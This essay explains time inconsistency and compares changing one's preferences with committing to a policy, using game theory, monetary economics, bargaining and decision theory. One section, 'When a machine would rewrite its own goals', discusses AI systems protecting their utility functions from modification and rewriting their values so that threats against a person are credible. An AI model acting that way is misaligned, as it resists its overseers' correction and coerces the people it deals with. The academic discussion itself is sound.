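# Changing One's Own Preferences or Committing to a Policy: Two Routes to the Plan That Is Best in Advance

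## Plans that are best beforehand and not afterwards

Time inconsistency is a conflict between the plan an agent would choose in advance and the action it prefers when the time comes. Threats are the standard example. A government may want kidnappers to believe that it never pays ransoms, but once they hold one of its citizens, paying can look like the smaller loss. Promises can create the same conflict. A borrower wants the lender to expect repayment, but would rather keep the money once the loan has arrived. Other parties can often foresee this change of mind, so they ignore the threat or reject the promise, and the agent loses the plan's benefits.

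An agent in this position can change its preferences so that it will be glad to carry out the plan, or it can commit itself to the plan and keep its preferences as they are. The two remedies look interchangeable in simple cases, but there is dispute about whether they are. The dispute is easiest to follow with numbers.

### The attacker and the defender

An attacker moves first and either attacks or refrains. If it attacks, the defender either retaliates or yields. Each side's payoffs come from its utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how much that side wants them. The gaps between the numbers matter as well as their order, because the defender will later have to weigh risks.

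| What happens | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker refrains | 0 | 10 |
| The attacker attacks, the defender yields | 4 | 6 |
| The attacker attacks, the defender retaliates | −4 | 1 |

One solves such a game by starting at the end. After an attack, the defender gets 6 by yielding and 1 by retaliating, so it yields. The attacker foresees this and attacks, because it gets 4 by attacking and 0 by not attacking, and the defender ends up with 6.

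The defender does better if the attacker expects it to retaliate. Attacking would then bring the attacker −4, so the attacker refrains, and the defender gets 10 without having to retaliate. Announcing "I will retaliate" is not enough, because it changes none of the payoffs in the table.

The successful threat is a Nash equilibrium, because if the attacker refrains and the defender stands ready to retaliate, neither can gain by switching alone. The German economist Reinhard Selten found that test too weak and, according to Econlib's biography of him, introduced subgame perfection in 1965 to rule out unreasonable equilibria. It requires every strategy to be the best one at each point of the game, including points that play never reaches. Once an attack has happened, retaliating is not the defender's best choice, so the only equilibrium left is the one in which the attacker attacks and the defender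 yields.

A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation the agent might meet. The defender here has only two, "retaliate if attacked" and "yield if attacked". Ex ante, before the situation arises, "retaliate if attacked" is worth 10 and "yield if attacked" is worth 6, provided the attacker knows which policy the defender has. Ex post, once the attack has happened, retaliating is worth 1 and yielding 6. "Retaliate if attacked" is therefore the ex ante optimal policy, meaning that it has the highest expected value by the defender's original values, judged before the defender observes anything.

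The defender lacks credibility. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use an AI-based strategic advantage to trample them, defines a credible commitment as a pledge that adversaries believe the other side will honour. Game theorists usually also require that the adversaries have good reason for the belief. The adversaries need not be certain. An attacker who puts the chance of retaliation at p expects 4(1 − p) − 4p, or 4 − 8p, from attacking, and will refrain if p exceeds one half.

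### Two ways to get the 10

Suppose the defender acquires a taste for retaliation that adds t to its payoff from retaliating. That payoff becomes 1 + t, which exceeds the 6 from yielding when t is greater than 5. With t = 6, the defender gets 7 from retaliating, and an attacker who knows this stays away. This is preference change, the remedy that the economists Thomas Schelling and Robert Frank made familiar. The defender would retaliate after an attack without being constrained to, because retaliating is now what it would most want to do.

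The taste can also be too strong. If t is above 9, retaliation is worth more than the 10 the defender gets from peace, and the defender will hope for an attack or even provoke one. So the useful range of t is from 5 to 9.

A distaste for yielding would also work if it lowered the payoff from yielding below 1. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), by Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, describes this version for an artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine with broad abilities at or above human level. The machine visibly gives itself a large penalty for breaking its word. Others then believe its threats and promises, so it will probably score higher by its *old* utility function than if it had kept that function.

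The other remedy is policy commitment. The defender still prefers 6 to 1 but has ensured that it will retaliate anyway. A machine can enforce the commitment. *Noncooperative dynamics in election interference* (2019) gives the example of the Soviet Union's "Dead Hand", an automated system for launching a nuclear counterstrike, which made a full-scale response credible even though carrying it out would have done enormous harm to both sides. An agent might also need no device if the way it makes decisions already commits it. An updateless agent follows the policy that was best before it made its observations, and in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), agents of a related kind get the benefits of precommitment without taking any extra step to commit themselves when their opponents can predict them accurately.

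If nothing goes wrong, both remedies lead to the same moves and payoffs. The attacker refrains and gets 0, and the defender gets 10. Someone who watched only the moves could not tell whether the defender relishes retaliation or dreads it.

### When the attack comes anyway

Deterrence sometimes fails. The attacker may misjudge the defender, act by accident, or not care about the consequences. Let e be the probability that an attack comes whatever the defender does to prevent it. A defender committed to retaliation gets 10 with probability 1 − e and 1 with probability e, for an expected payoff of 10 − 9e. A defender that would yield is always attacked and gets 6. Commitment is therefore better only if 10 − 9e is greater than 6, which means e must be below 4/9, or about 44 percent. The expected payoff from commitment is 9.1 at e = 0.1 but 5.5 at e = 0.5, where the defender would do better not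 to commit.

That margin is generous only because retaliation is assumed to be merely unpleasant. If the defender's payoff from retaliating is r instead of 1, the condition becomes e < 4/(10 − r). With r = −90, the tolerable chance of failure drops to 4 percent.

Nuclear deterrence is the extreme case. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka (1987) examined a nation that can prevent an attack only by truly intending to retaliate, because a bluff would probably leak. If the attack came, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Forming the intention still looks right if the odds are good enough. In Kavka's account, the nation accepts some risk of having to retaliate and may have no desire to do so.

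In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz argued that uncertainty stops people from binding themselves more often. He wrote that people will also pay to keep their options open, because they do not know what they will want later or what opportunities they will have.

The formula 10 − 9e applies to both remedies when outcomes are measured by the defender's original values. By the new values, a defender with a taste of 6 gets 7 from an attack followed by retaliation, so its expected utility is 10 − 3e, which is never less than 7. It will approve of having changed even when e is 0.9, although by its original values it can then expect only 1.9 and would have had 6 by yielding. Any taste strong enough to make retaliation attractive after an attack also makes the changed defender approve of the change at every value of e, and a strong enough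 distaste for yielding has the same effect. The defender's later satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that the change was a good idea, and success is usually judged by the utility function the agent had before the change.

### Spendthrifts, flood plains and central bankers

Economists first worked out the problem for a single person planning over time. Strotz imagined a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over future dates and gives each date a weight that depends on how far off it is. Someone who gives today a weight of 1, tomorrow 0.5 and the day after 0.4 would plan to wait for 15 the day after tomorrow rather than take 10 tomorrow, since 15 × 0.4 is 6 and 10 × 0.5 is 5. A day later, the 10 is available at once and counts in full, while the 15 counts for 7.5, so the person takes the 10 even though nothing unexpected has happened. Strotz proved that a consumer who is free to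 reconsider will keep to the original plan only if the weights fall at a constant rate, so that the relative importance of two future dates stays the same as they approach.

Strotz saw two sensible responses. A person can precommit by removing later options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz reported taking an annual salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, for example, despite the lost interest. Where precommitment is impossible, a person can choose the best plan among those that the later self will follow, which Strotz called consistent planning. In the attack game, consistent planning means accepting the 6.

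Later in the same article, Strotz came close to the distinction between changing one's wants and governing them. Strotz supposed that upbringing gives some impatient children new tastes, so that as adults they are not attracted to precommitment. Others keep their old tastes and merely learn to behave consistently, but those tastes still show occasionally in "splurges, binges, and extravagances". Strotz had no data to test this, but it suggests looking for a difference between the remedies in the moments when control slips.

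The defender's problem has a different source, since its utilities stay the same throughout. The same is true of the governments studied in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977). The paper assumed a fixed and agreed objective and policymakers who understood the effects of their actions, and found that choosing the best action in each period still failed to achieve the best result. A government has this problem whenever people act today on what they expect it to do tomorrow. The background paper to Kydland and Prescott's Nobel prize, *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2004), attributes the inconsistency in Strotz's case to preferences that shift over time and in theirs to the constraints.

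One of their examples has almost the same structure as the attack game. A society would prefer that nobody build houses on a certain flood plain, but once houses stand there, the best course is to protect them with costly dams and levees. Builders know this, so they build, and the government pays for the protection. If builders could rely on the government to refuse, they would not build there, and no protection would be needed.

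Their two-period model shows exactly what the later decision-maker leaves out. Let S be society's welfare, x₁ and x₂ what private agents do in each period, and g₂ the government's policy in the second. When the government plans ahead, its calculation of the best g₂ includes the term

(∂x₁/∂g₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

The first factor is the effect of tomorrow's policy on behaviour today, and the bracket measures how much that behaviour matters to welfare, both directly and through its later consequences. By the second period x₁ is fixed, so the government drops the whole term and picks a different policy, one that Kydland and Prescott call "consistent but not optimal". Similarly, when the defender compares 6 with 1 after an attack, it leaves out the value of deterrence because the attack has already happened.

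Economists then proposed both remedies for a practical problem, inflation. In the version that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences sets out, unemployment falls below its natural rate u* only when inflation exceeds what people expected, by α for each point of surprise. The government aims at a lower rate of unemployment, ku*, with k less than 1, and gives inflation a weight γ in its objective. People see the temptation and expect inflation, so there is no surprise and unemployment stays at u*. Inflation settles at

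α(1 − k)u*/γ,

and the public has put up with it for nothing.

Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that would take effect only after a two-year delay, making it nearly impossible to respond to momentary temptations. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed handing monetary policy to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and so has a higher γ. This is preference change by delegation, because society appoints someone with different values instead of changing its own.

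A binding rule of zero inflation removes the excess inflation completely, while doubling γ only halves it. In the attack game, by contrast, a taste slightly above 5 solves the problem completely. But a banker can respond to an oil shock, which a simple rule cannot do. According to the Academy's paper, such rules may make output fluctuate so much that plain discretion would be preferable, and Rogoff's banker is a balance between credibility and flexibility. From the early 1990s, New Zealand, Sweden, the United Kingdom and other countries reformed their central banks, drawing on this research.

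### What the simple game leaves open

The game assumes that a defender can bind itself. It is easy to picture a machine doing this, but much less clear that a firm intention alone could, and philosophers have argued about it since the 1970s. Kavka held that a rational and morally good agent cannot form an intention to do what it knows it will have conclusive reason not to do, even when having the intention would be useful. David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt the intention, it is rational to act on it, though Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, notes that Gauthier later abandoned this view. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, treated the rationality of the intention and the rationality of the act as separate questions, neither of which settles the other. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, thought that everyone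 had wrongly held preferences fixed. On this view, if having different preferences would serve an agent's present ones, it is rational to change them, and retaliation then follows without paradox.

Even if both routes are open, there is no reason within the game itself to prefer one, because the two defenders act the same way and earn the same payoffs. Any reason must come from details the game leaves out. A real attacker must find out about the taste or the device before either can deter an attack. After an attack, retaliation leaves the two sides with −4 and 1, so many settlements would be better for both, and it is unclear which defender would be more willing to renegotiate. An outsider who stands to profit from the fight might try to provoke either defender into it.

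The two routes also differ in whether the defender is likely to want to reverse them. A defender that still prefers 6 to 1 has a motive to dismantle its device, which weakens deterrence but helps if the commitment turns out to be a mistake. A defender that has come to enjoy retaliation may see nothing to correct, even though its original values ranked retaliation last and it acquired the new taste only to serve them. The details of the change determine how much of those values remains and whether the taste stays confined to the attackers it was meant for.

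## The case for changing what the agent wants

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe the limit is $16,000. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, advised such a buyer to make $16,000 the true limit, since true claims are usually easier to prove than false ones. The buyer could sign an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price went above $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to the buyer. A seller who sees the bet can accept $16,000 or keep the house.

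The bet is an outside device that leaves the buyer's tastes unchanged. But a buyer who hated paying more than $16,000 as much as losing $5,000 would be in the same position without a bet. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) describes threats, promises and other commitments as ways for a player to visibly and irreversibly reduce some of its own payoffs. That description covers both cases, because the bet and the distaste each lower the buyer's payoff from paying more than $16,000. If the other side can see the change, it has the same reason to respond to either.

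Advocates of preference change argue that an agent that wants to keep its word or take revenge needs no bet, contract or automatic mechanism, because it now prefers to act on its commitment. If the defender in the attack game has a strong enough desire to retaliate, its threat passes even Selten's test.

Schelling thought a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is. A man who threatens to stab himself on a stranger's porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. Schelling also repeated a report that patients in mental hospitals often seem to cultivate values that make them hard to discipline, such as a careless attitude to injury. He concluded that it can be rational to wish to be less than fully rational. Changing one's preferences offers much the same advantage with less sacrifice, because a defender who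 relishes retaliation can still reason as well as before.

The change can be small. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (Halpern, Heller and Winter, 2023) studies players who only stop distinguishing between some of their payoffs. In one example, a car buyer tries to treat prices of $20,000 and $22,000 as equally bad, and both as worse than $16,000, hoping to get an offer near $16,000.

They also applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated. In their version, mutual cooperation gives each player 10 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 11 and leaves the other with 0. If both players visibly treat all payoffs of 10 or more as equal, neither sees any gain in defecting against a cooperator, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Each would still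 defect against a defector, because 1 is better than 0. The arrangement is rather delicate, because the players are only indifferent to betraying each other and mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

### Conscience and anger

People cannot edit their utility functions at will, but they may already have tastes that lead them to carry out the plan that is best in advance. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asked whether the self-interested calculator of economics textbooks would choose to have a conscience. In Frank's example, a blush that gives away a lie is embarrassing at the time, but people who need someone they can trust will prefer to deal with a known blusher. Frank built a model in which tastes depend on how well they help people bind themselves to actions that will later look unattractive. The resulting tastes are very different from those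 that conventional economic models assume.

Frank extended the argument to the emotions in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises his view that guilt keeps people from cheating when a cool calculation favours it, and that anger makes them punish a cheat even when, by the same calculation, punishing would do them more harm than good.

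It is debatable whether this is preference change. Someone who feels guilty about cheating may no longer want to cheat, or may want to as much as ever and hold back. The review article *Emotions as strategic signals* favours something like the second reading. It argues that Frank's theory amounts to a version of David Gauthier's "constrained maximization", the idea that a rational agent can be disposed to cooperate with similarly disposed people even when cheating would pay more. The article adds that this idea has met devastating criticism. On that reading, Frank's honest person resembles someone who follows a policy. The 1987 paper, however, is framed in terms of tastes and utility functions. Its basic point is that people can do better by their old preferences after coming to care about something else, and this holds for anyone whose tastes really do change.

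### When a machine would rewrite its own goals

Software might be able to do deliberately what Frank imagined for people. In *The basic AI drives*, however, Omohundro (2008) expected almost all advanced AI systems to protect their utility functions from modification. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström illustrate the reason with a machine that wants only paperclips. If it considers switching its goal to thumbtacks, it will judge the switch by the number of paperclips that would result, so it will probably keep its current goal.

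One of the exceptions Omohundro allowed is strategic. A machine could add a term to its utility function that favours revenge even when revenge sets back its other goals, and then reveal the term to an opponent, who may decide not to attack. A machine that judges changes by its old goal would normally keep that goal, but here it has reason to change it, because a machine that nobody attacks can make more paperclips. Omohundro noted the complication that the opponent has to believe what the machine reveals.

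Miller and colleagues turned this exception into a general account. They hold that a rational machine should change its utility function if and only if it expects to do better by its current one. For that to happen, two other conditions will usually have to hold as well:

- The machine cares how other agents will treat it. One that quickly became the most powerful agent anywhere would have little reason to change.
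- Other agents can observe its utility function at least in part. If they could not, they would treat it exactly as before.

The defender in the attack game meets all these conditions if the attacker can see the defender's taste for retaliation. Miller and colleagues say that an agent cannot always do as well by keeping its old values and acting differently as it could by changing its values, since others may be responding to the values themselves.

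The main example is a game with two periods. In the first, a person called Alice plays either Nice or Mean. The machine promises to reward her in the second period if she plays Nice. Suppose that her playing Nice adds 5 to the machine's payoff and rewarding her subtracts 2. Once she has played Nice, the machine gets 5 if it breaks its promise and 3 if it keeps it, so it will break the promise. Alice foresees this and plays Mean, which leaves the machine with 0.

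Now suppose the machine visibly gives itself a penalty of 3 for breaking its word. Breaking the promise is then worth 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from keeping it, so Alice can count on the reward and plays Nice. The machine ends up with 3 by its old utility function and never suffers the penalty. The same penalty makes a threat to punish Alice for playing Mean credible, provided that punishing her would lower the machine's utility by less than 3. A successful threat leaves the machine better off than a promise does, because it gets the full 5 without having to reward Alice.

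A reputation for honesty could partly serve the same purpose without a change of values. Miller and colleagues accept that reputation reduces the benefit of self-modification when the machine expects to play again, but they argue that the immediate gain from cheating may be too large for reputation to deter it. A bad reputation also does less harm to a machine that can rewrite its values, since it could cheat Alice today and win back trust tomorrow by adopting a new utility function. Others will therefore rely less on its reputation. And once people know that the machine could make itself honest, they may take its failure to do so as a sign of dishonesty.

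### Two agents who both insist on 80

Miller and colleagues also consider two agents who must divide $100 and who both get nothing if they cannot agree. If one acquires an enormous aversion to receiving less than $80, the other will probably accept $20, because it can see that offering less than $80 would fail and $20 is better than nothing. If both acquire this aversion, no division satisfies both, and they get nothing. By their original values, either would have preferred $50, or even $20, to nothing.

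Whether the aversion earns the agent more money therefore depends on how common it is. Let p be the probability that the other agent insists on $80, and assume that two ordinary agents split the money equally. An insistent agent expects 80(1 − p) dollars. An ordinary agent expects 50(1 − p) + 20p dollars, because it gives way when it meets an insistent one. Insisting earns more on average only if p is below 0.6.

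Each agent also has a reason to change its preferences first, because an agent that sees the other already insisting on $80 should keep its ordinary preferences and take the $20. Schelling described the same contest in an imaginary culture where saying "cross my heart" makes an offer absolutely binding. Whoever makes the first firm offer wins. But if people bargain by letter, both may sign before either letter arrives, leaving them stuck with incompatible demands. Preference change carries this risk whenever an agent cannot check what the other side has done before changing its own preferences.

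### A firm with a taste for sales

A firm can earn more money by having a strange preference than by wanting money. Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output. They have no costs, and each chooses its output without seeing the other's choice. A firm that sells q units while its rival sells r earns q(12 − q − r), which is highest when q = (12 − r)/2. When each sells 4, neither can earn more by changing its output alone. The price is then 4, and each earns 16.

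Each firm would like the other to sell less. The first could announce that it will sell 6, hoping its rival will respond by selling only 3. But if the rival did sell 3, the first firm would profit most by selling 4.5, so the rival has no reason to believe the announcement.

Now suppose that the first firm visibly acquires a taste for sales worth 3 per unit. It maximises q(12 − q − r) + 3q, so its best output rises to (15 − r)/2. The rival still follows the old formula. Both formulas hold only when the first firm sells 6 and the rival sells 3, and the first firm then earns 18 by its original measure.

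| Who has the taste for sales | First firm sells | Rival sells | Price | First firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| The first firm, and the rival knows | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| The first firm, but the rival does not know | 5.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 13.75 | 10 |
| Both firms, and both know | 5 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

All of the gain comes from the rival's response. If the rival doesn't know about the taste and keeps selling 4, the first firm sells too much and its profit falls to 13.75.

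The taste also has to be the right size. With a visible taste worth s per unit, the first firm's profit is 16 + 4s/3 − 2s²/9. It peaks at 18 when s is 3 and falls back to 16, the profit with no taste, when s is 6. Any stronger taste leaves the firm worse off than having none.

When both firms have a taste for selling, they oversupply the market and earn 10 each. Neither would gain by giving up the taste alone, because a firm with ordinary preferences earns only 9 against a rival that likes selling. Both would be better off if neither had changed, though the outcome is less bad than when two agents both insist on $80.

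### Hiring someone who wants something different

Instead of coming to love sales, the owner of the first firm can hire a manager who already does, or write a contract that rewards the manager for sales as well as profit. If the manager makes the decisions and the rival knows the manager's incentives, the firm sells 6 as before. The owner still cares only about profit and earns 18, minus the cost of employing the manager.

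Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied owners who write such contracts when their competitors do too. When firms compete on quantity, as in the example, owners pay their managers more for an extra unit of production than it adds to the firm's profit. When firms sell differentiated goods and compete on price, owners pay less than the extra profit. A manager with weaker incentives to sell charges more, which encourages the rival to raise its prices too. A preference that is useful in one market can therefore be harmful in another. Fershtman and Judd also found that, when firms compete on quantity, owners depart less from plain profit maximisation if they are uncertain about costs.

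Schelling made the general argument for delegation with a small game. Column moves first and chooses left or right. Row sees the choice and picks top or bottom. A third person has no decision to make at first, but receives a payoff that depends on the outcome.

| Moves | Row's payoff | Column's payoff | Third person's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then top | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Left, then bottom | 0 | 4 | 1 |
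| Right, then top | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Right, then bottom | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Row would answer left with top and right with bottom. Column foresees this and goes right, which gives Column 5 instead of 3 and Row only 1. If Row irrevocably hands its move to the third person, who prefers top in either case, Column can expect 3 from left and 2 from right. Column therefore goes left, and Row gets 5. Even if Row had to pay the third person's 2 out of its own winnings, it would keep 3, which is still more than 1.

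Schelling's real examples include military commanders whose motives are known and the use of thugs to collect extortion money. Car insurance is a more ordinary case. Schelling says an insurance company can threaten to sue more effectively than a private citizen negotiating a settlement, because the company has to protect its reputation in future claims.

A bargaining agent can also help by carrying instructions that nobody can change in time, which is closer to policy commitment. A messenger ordered to pay no more than $16,000 may think the order foolish, whereas the insurer and the sales-loving manager are pursuing their own goals.

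### Cases nobody listed, and no enforcer

An agent with the right preference can work out what to do in situations that nobody considered beforehand. Suppose the first firm has either a taste for sales worth 3 per unit or a contract to sell exactly 6 units. Before production starts, both firms learn that demand has changed.

If the price is now 18 minus total output, the firm with the taste sells 8 and earns 40. The firm with the contract sells 6 and earns 36, the same as a firm with no commitment. If demand falls and the price is 6 minus total output, the firm with the taste sells 4 and earns 4, the same as an uncommitted firm. The firm with the contract has to sell 6 units at a price of zero.

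A contract that tied output to demand, requiring the firm to sell 9 units in the strong market and 3 in the weak one, would have earned 40.5 and 4.5, slightly more than the taste did. But somebody would have had to foresee the change in demand and write it into the contract. A preference therefore has the greatest advantage when the future is hard to describe, which is also why a government might choose Rogoff's inflation-averse banker over a fixed rule.

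Specifying the right preference may be just as hard. Miller and colleagues consider a machine that gives itself a strong aversion to giving in to blackmail. They point out that someone who insists on at least $80 of the $100 looks much like a blackmailer, and ask how the machine would distinguish that person from one who reasonably asks for $50, or from a barista who won't hand over a $3.95 coffee without payment. A machine with too broad an aversion might refuse useful deals, including paying some of its enemies to become allies.

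Preferences also need no one to enforce them. The house buyer's bet works only as long as the third party insists on being paid. Schelling noted that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. If the buyer truly hates paying more than $16,000, the seller has no third party to bargain with.

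Some experimental evidence suggests that people will act on such feelings even when nobody is there to make them. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to share some money and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection leaves both with nothing, and about 60 to 70 percent of responders reject unfair offers. *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* describes a version in which responders who reject lose their own share but the proposer keeps theirs. Between 30 and 40 percent of responders still rejected unfair offers, and the rate was similar when the proposer would never find out. The study interprets this as support for the view that emotions work as commitment devices. It does not show that anger deters unfair offers, and anger could not have deterred them in the private version, where proposers never learned of the rejection.

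## The case for adopting a policy and keeping the original values

If money was all they originally cared about, the responders who turned down unfair offers in private would have done better with a rule such as "reject unfair offers when the proposer will find out". Proposers who knew of the rule would have had the same reason to be fair in the ordinary game, and the rule would have cost responders nothing in the private game. An agent can limit a policy to the cases where it helps, whereas a taste operates whenever something triggers it.

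In the attack game, a defender that commits to retaliating gains the same advantage as one that changes its preferences to favor retaliation. Because it keeps its original values, it has no reason to provoke an attack, as a defender with too strong a taste for retaliation might. It can also still see when the commitment is a bad bet. Advocates of policy commitment conclude that an agent can get the benefit of being predictable without giving up its values. The commitment can come from outside the agent, from its own resolve, or from the method it uses to make all its decisions.

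### Ulysses and the cost of the rope

Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that the Sirens' song could not keep him from sailing home. *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (McClennen, 1993) used the story to compare three kinds of agent. A myopic agent plans to sail past, hears the song and abandons the plan. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would abandon the plan and arranges to be tied up. A resolute agent plans to sail past and does so without being tied.

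McClennen set aside the reading in which the song overpowers Ulysses as an addictive drug would. The agents in the article think clearly throughout and learn nothing unexpected. They abandon a good plan because they reconsider it at every step and consider only what they can still gain.

External restraint works for such an agent, but it has drawbacks. If the agent hires an enforcer, it has to pay a fee. It also gives up some freedom and may be unable to release itself when circumstances change. Ulysses, for example, would have been in trouble if the crew had mutinied while he was tied to the mast. If the agent could carry out the plan unaided, it would avoid all of these drawbacks.

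### Resolve in place of a rope

McClennen illustrated the saving with a game between two players, A and B. At the start, A can either pay a third party to guarantee A's good behaviour or rely on B's trust. If A relies on trust, B either cooperates or protects itself. If B cooperates, A can then keep to the plan or exploit B. The numbers below only rank the outcomes, and higher is better.

| What happens | A | B |
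|---|---|---|
| A pays for a guarantee | 3 | 3 |
| A relies on trust, B cooperates, A keeps to the plan | 4 | 4 |
| A relies on trust, B cooperates, A exploits B | 5 | 1 |
| A relies on trust, B protects itself | 2 | 2 |

Once B has cooperated, A prefers the 5 it would get by abandoning the plan to the 4 it would get by keeping to it. If B expects A to act on that preference, B protects itself and both get 2. A therefore does better to pay for the guarantee, which leaves both with 3. But if A is resolute and B knows it, B cooperates, A keeps to the plan, and both get 4.

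McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent adopts the plan with the best consequences and then treats it as a constraint on later choices, though new information about the outcomes can release the agent from the plan. McClennen also accepted that the case for resolve is weaker for agents who doubt their own ability to choose rationally.

Resolute choice conflicts with separability, the principle that an agent partway through a plan should choose as it would if it faced the same remaining options with no history behind them. If A were simply offered a choice between 5 and 4, it would take the 5, so separability requires A to take the 5 after B has cooperated as well. A resolute A treats having adopted the plan as a reason to take the 4.

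Resolute choice counts as policy commitment here because the agent's utility function over outcomes stays the same, but the distinction between policy commitment and preference change is less sharp than the story of Ulysses suggests. *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen, 1988) says that a rational agent never acts against the preferences it has for *actions* at the time of choice. A resolute agent prefers the action of keeping to the plan, although it would rank the outcomes differently if it considered them separately from the plan.

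### Acting as if one had other preferences

David Gauthier gave a similar defence of keeping agreements in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He contrasted a "straightforward maximizer", who always takes the action with the best consequences for itself, with a "constrained maximizer", who cooperates with people it expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else.

Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Two straightforward maximizers get 2 each, while two constrained maximizers who recognise each other get 3 each. Either constrained maximizer could have got 4 by defecting while the other cooperated, so neither gains from the choice to cooperate. As McClennen explains Gauthier's argument, the constrained maximizer gains from its opportunities to choose, because others let it into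 arrangements from which they would exclude a straightforward maximizer.

The gain depends on how well people can tell the two types apart. Suppose constrained maximizers always recognise one another but mistake a straightforward maximizer for one of their own with probability m. If a fraction c of the population is constrained, a constrained maximizer's expected payoff is 3c + (1 − c)(2 − m), and a straightforward maximizer's is 2 + 2mc. Constrained maximizers do better when m is below c/(1 + c). This limit is one third if half the population is constrained, and one eleventh if a tenth is.

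The economist Amartya Sen had already separated what people want from how they choose, in "Choice, Orderings and Morality" (1974). MacIntosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, sets out the three rankings that Sen compared. Each runs from best to worst:

- With ordinary prisoner's dilemma preferences, a person most wants to defect against a cooperator, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector.
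- With "assurance game" preferences, mutual cooperation moves to the top and the rest of the order stays the same. Such a person cooperates if sure that the other will.
- With "other-regarding" preferences, the order is mutual cooperation, cooperating with a defector, defecting against a cooperator, and mutual defection. Such a person cooperates whatever the other does.

Sen showed that two people with the first ranking do better *by that ranking*, getting 3 each instead of 2, if both act as if they had the third. Acting as if they had the second also works if each is sure the other will cooperate. Neither person has to acquire the moral preferences, although Sen thought society should encourage people to have them or to act as if they did. Someone who inferred these people's wants from their behaviour would get them wrong, because they choose by one ranking and measure their welfare by another.

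MacIntosh objected that adopting the other-regarding ranking is good advice for a pair but bad advice for an individual. If only one player acts on that ranking, that player gets 1 against a defector, and gets 3 against a cooperator when defecting would have brought 4. Following Gauthier, a person could adopt the ranking only towards people who do the same. But once the other player has chosen, the person would do better to drop the disposition and defect. An irrevocable disposition would prevent that, though MacIntosh says it would force cooperation without making it rational. The same objection applies to Gauthier's constrained maximizer. Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a person is rewarded for intending to drink something unpleasant, raises a similar doubt about resolve in general.

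### The updateless procedure

Resolute agents and constrained maximizers see what they would gain by deviating and then choose not to, whereas an updateless agent never uses that gain to decide. Wei Dai proposed the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the later work also appeared. Dai treated the agent as a program whose input is all its memories and observations and whose output is its action, and asked which output the program should return for each input.

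In Dai's first version, the agent chose an action only for the input it had received. A revised version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets it out formally, and it comes to four steps:

1. List the policies. Each policy f assigns an action to every observation the agent might make.
2. For each policy, estimate the probability M(f, E) that the world's history would be E if the agent followed f. These estimates use the agent's beliefs from before it observed anything.
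3. Score each policy with the original utility function U, by adding up M(f, E) × U(E) over all histories.
4. Find the policy with the highest score. Whatever the agent then observes, it takes the action that this policy assigns to the observation.

The utility function in step 3 is the same before and after the observation. In the attack game, the procedure selects "retaliate if attacked" when the chance of an unpreventable attack is 10 percent and "yield if attacked" when it is 50 percent. At 10 percent, an updateless defender that is attacked retaliates, even though yielding would then give it more utility. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes part of the idea as getting rid of subgame perfection, the test Selten used to rule out the defender's threat.

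The revision in UDT 1.1 matters when an agent has to coordinate with itself. In an example on LessWrong, an experimenter flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. An agent that considers one observation at a time may take the $10 because it expects its counterpart to do the same. An agent using UDT 1.1 compares all four policies and takes the $20 whichever way the coin lands.

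An updateless agent can still learn. Dai described an agent that watches balls being drawn one at a time from an urn of five red and five white balls, and predicts the colour of the next. The best policy gives red a probability of 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball has been removed, as ordinary probability theory would. The policy already contains the right response to each sequence of draws, so the agent doesn't need to revise its beliefs explicitly.

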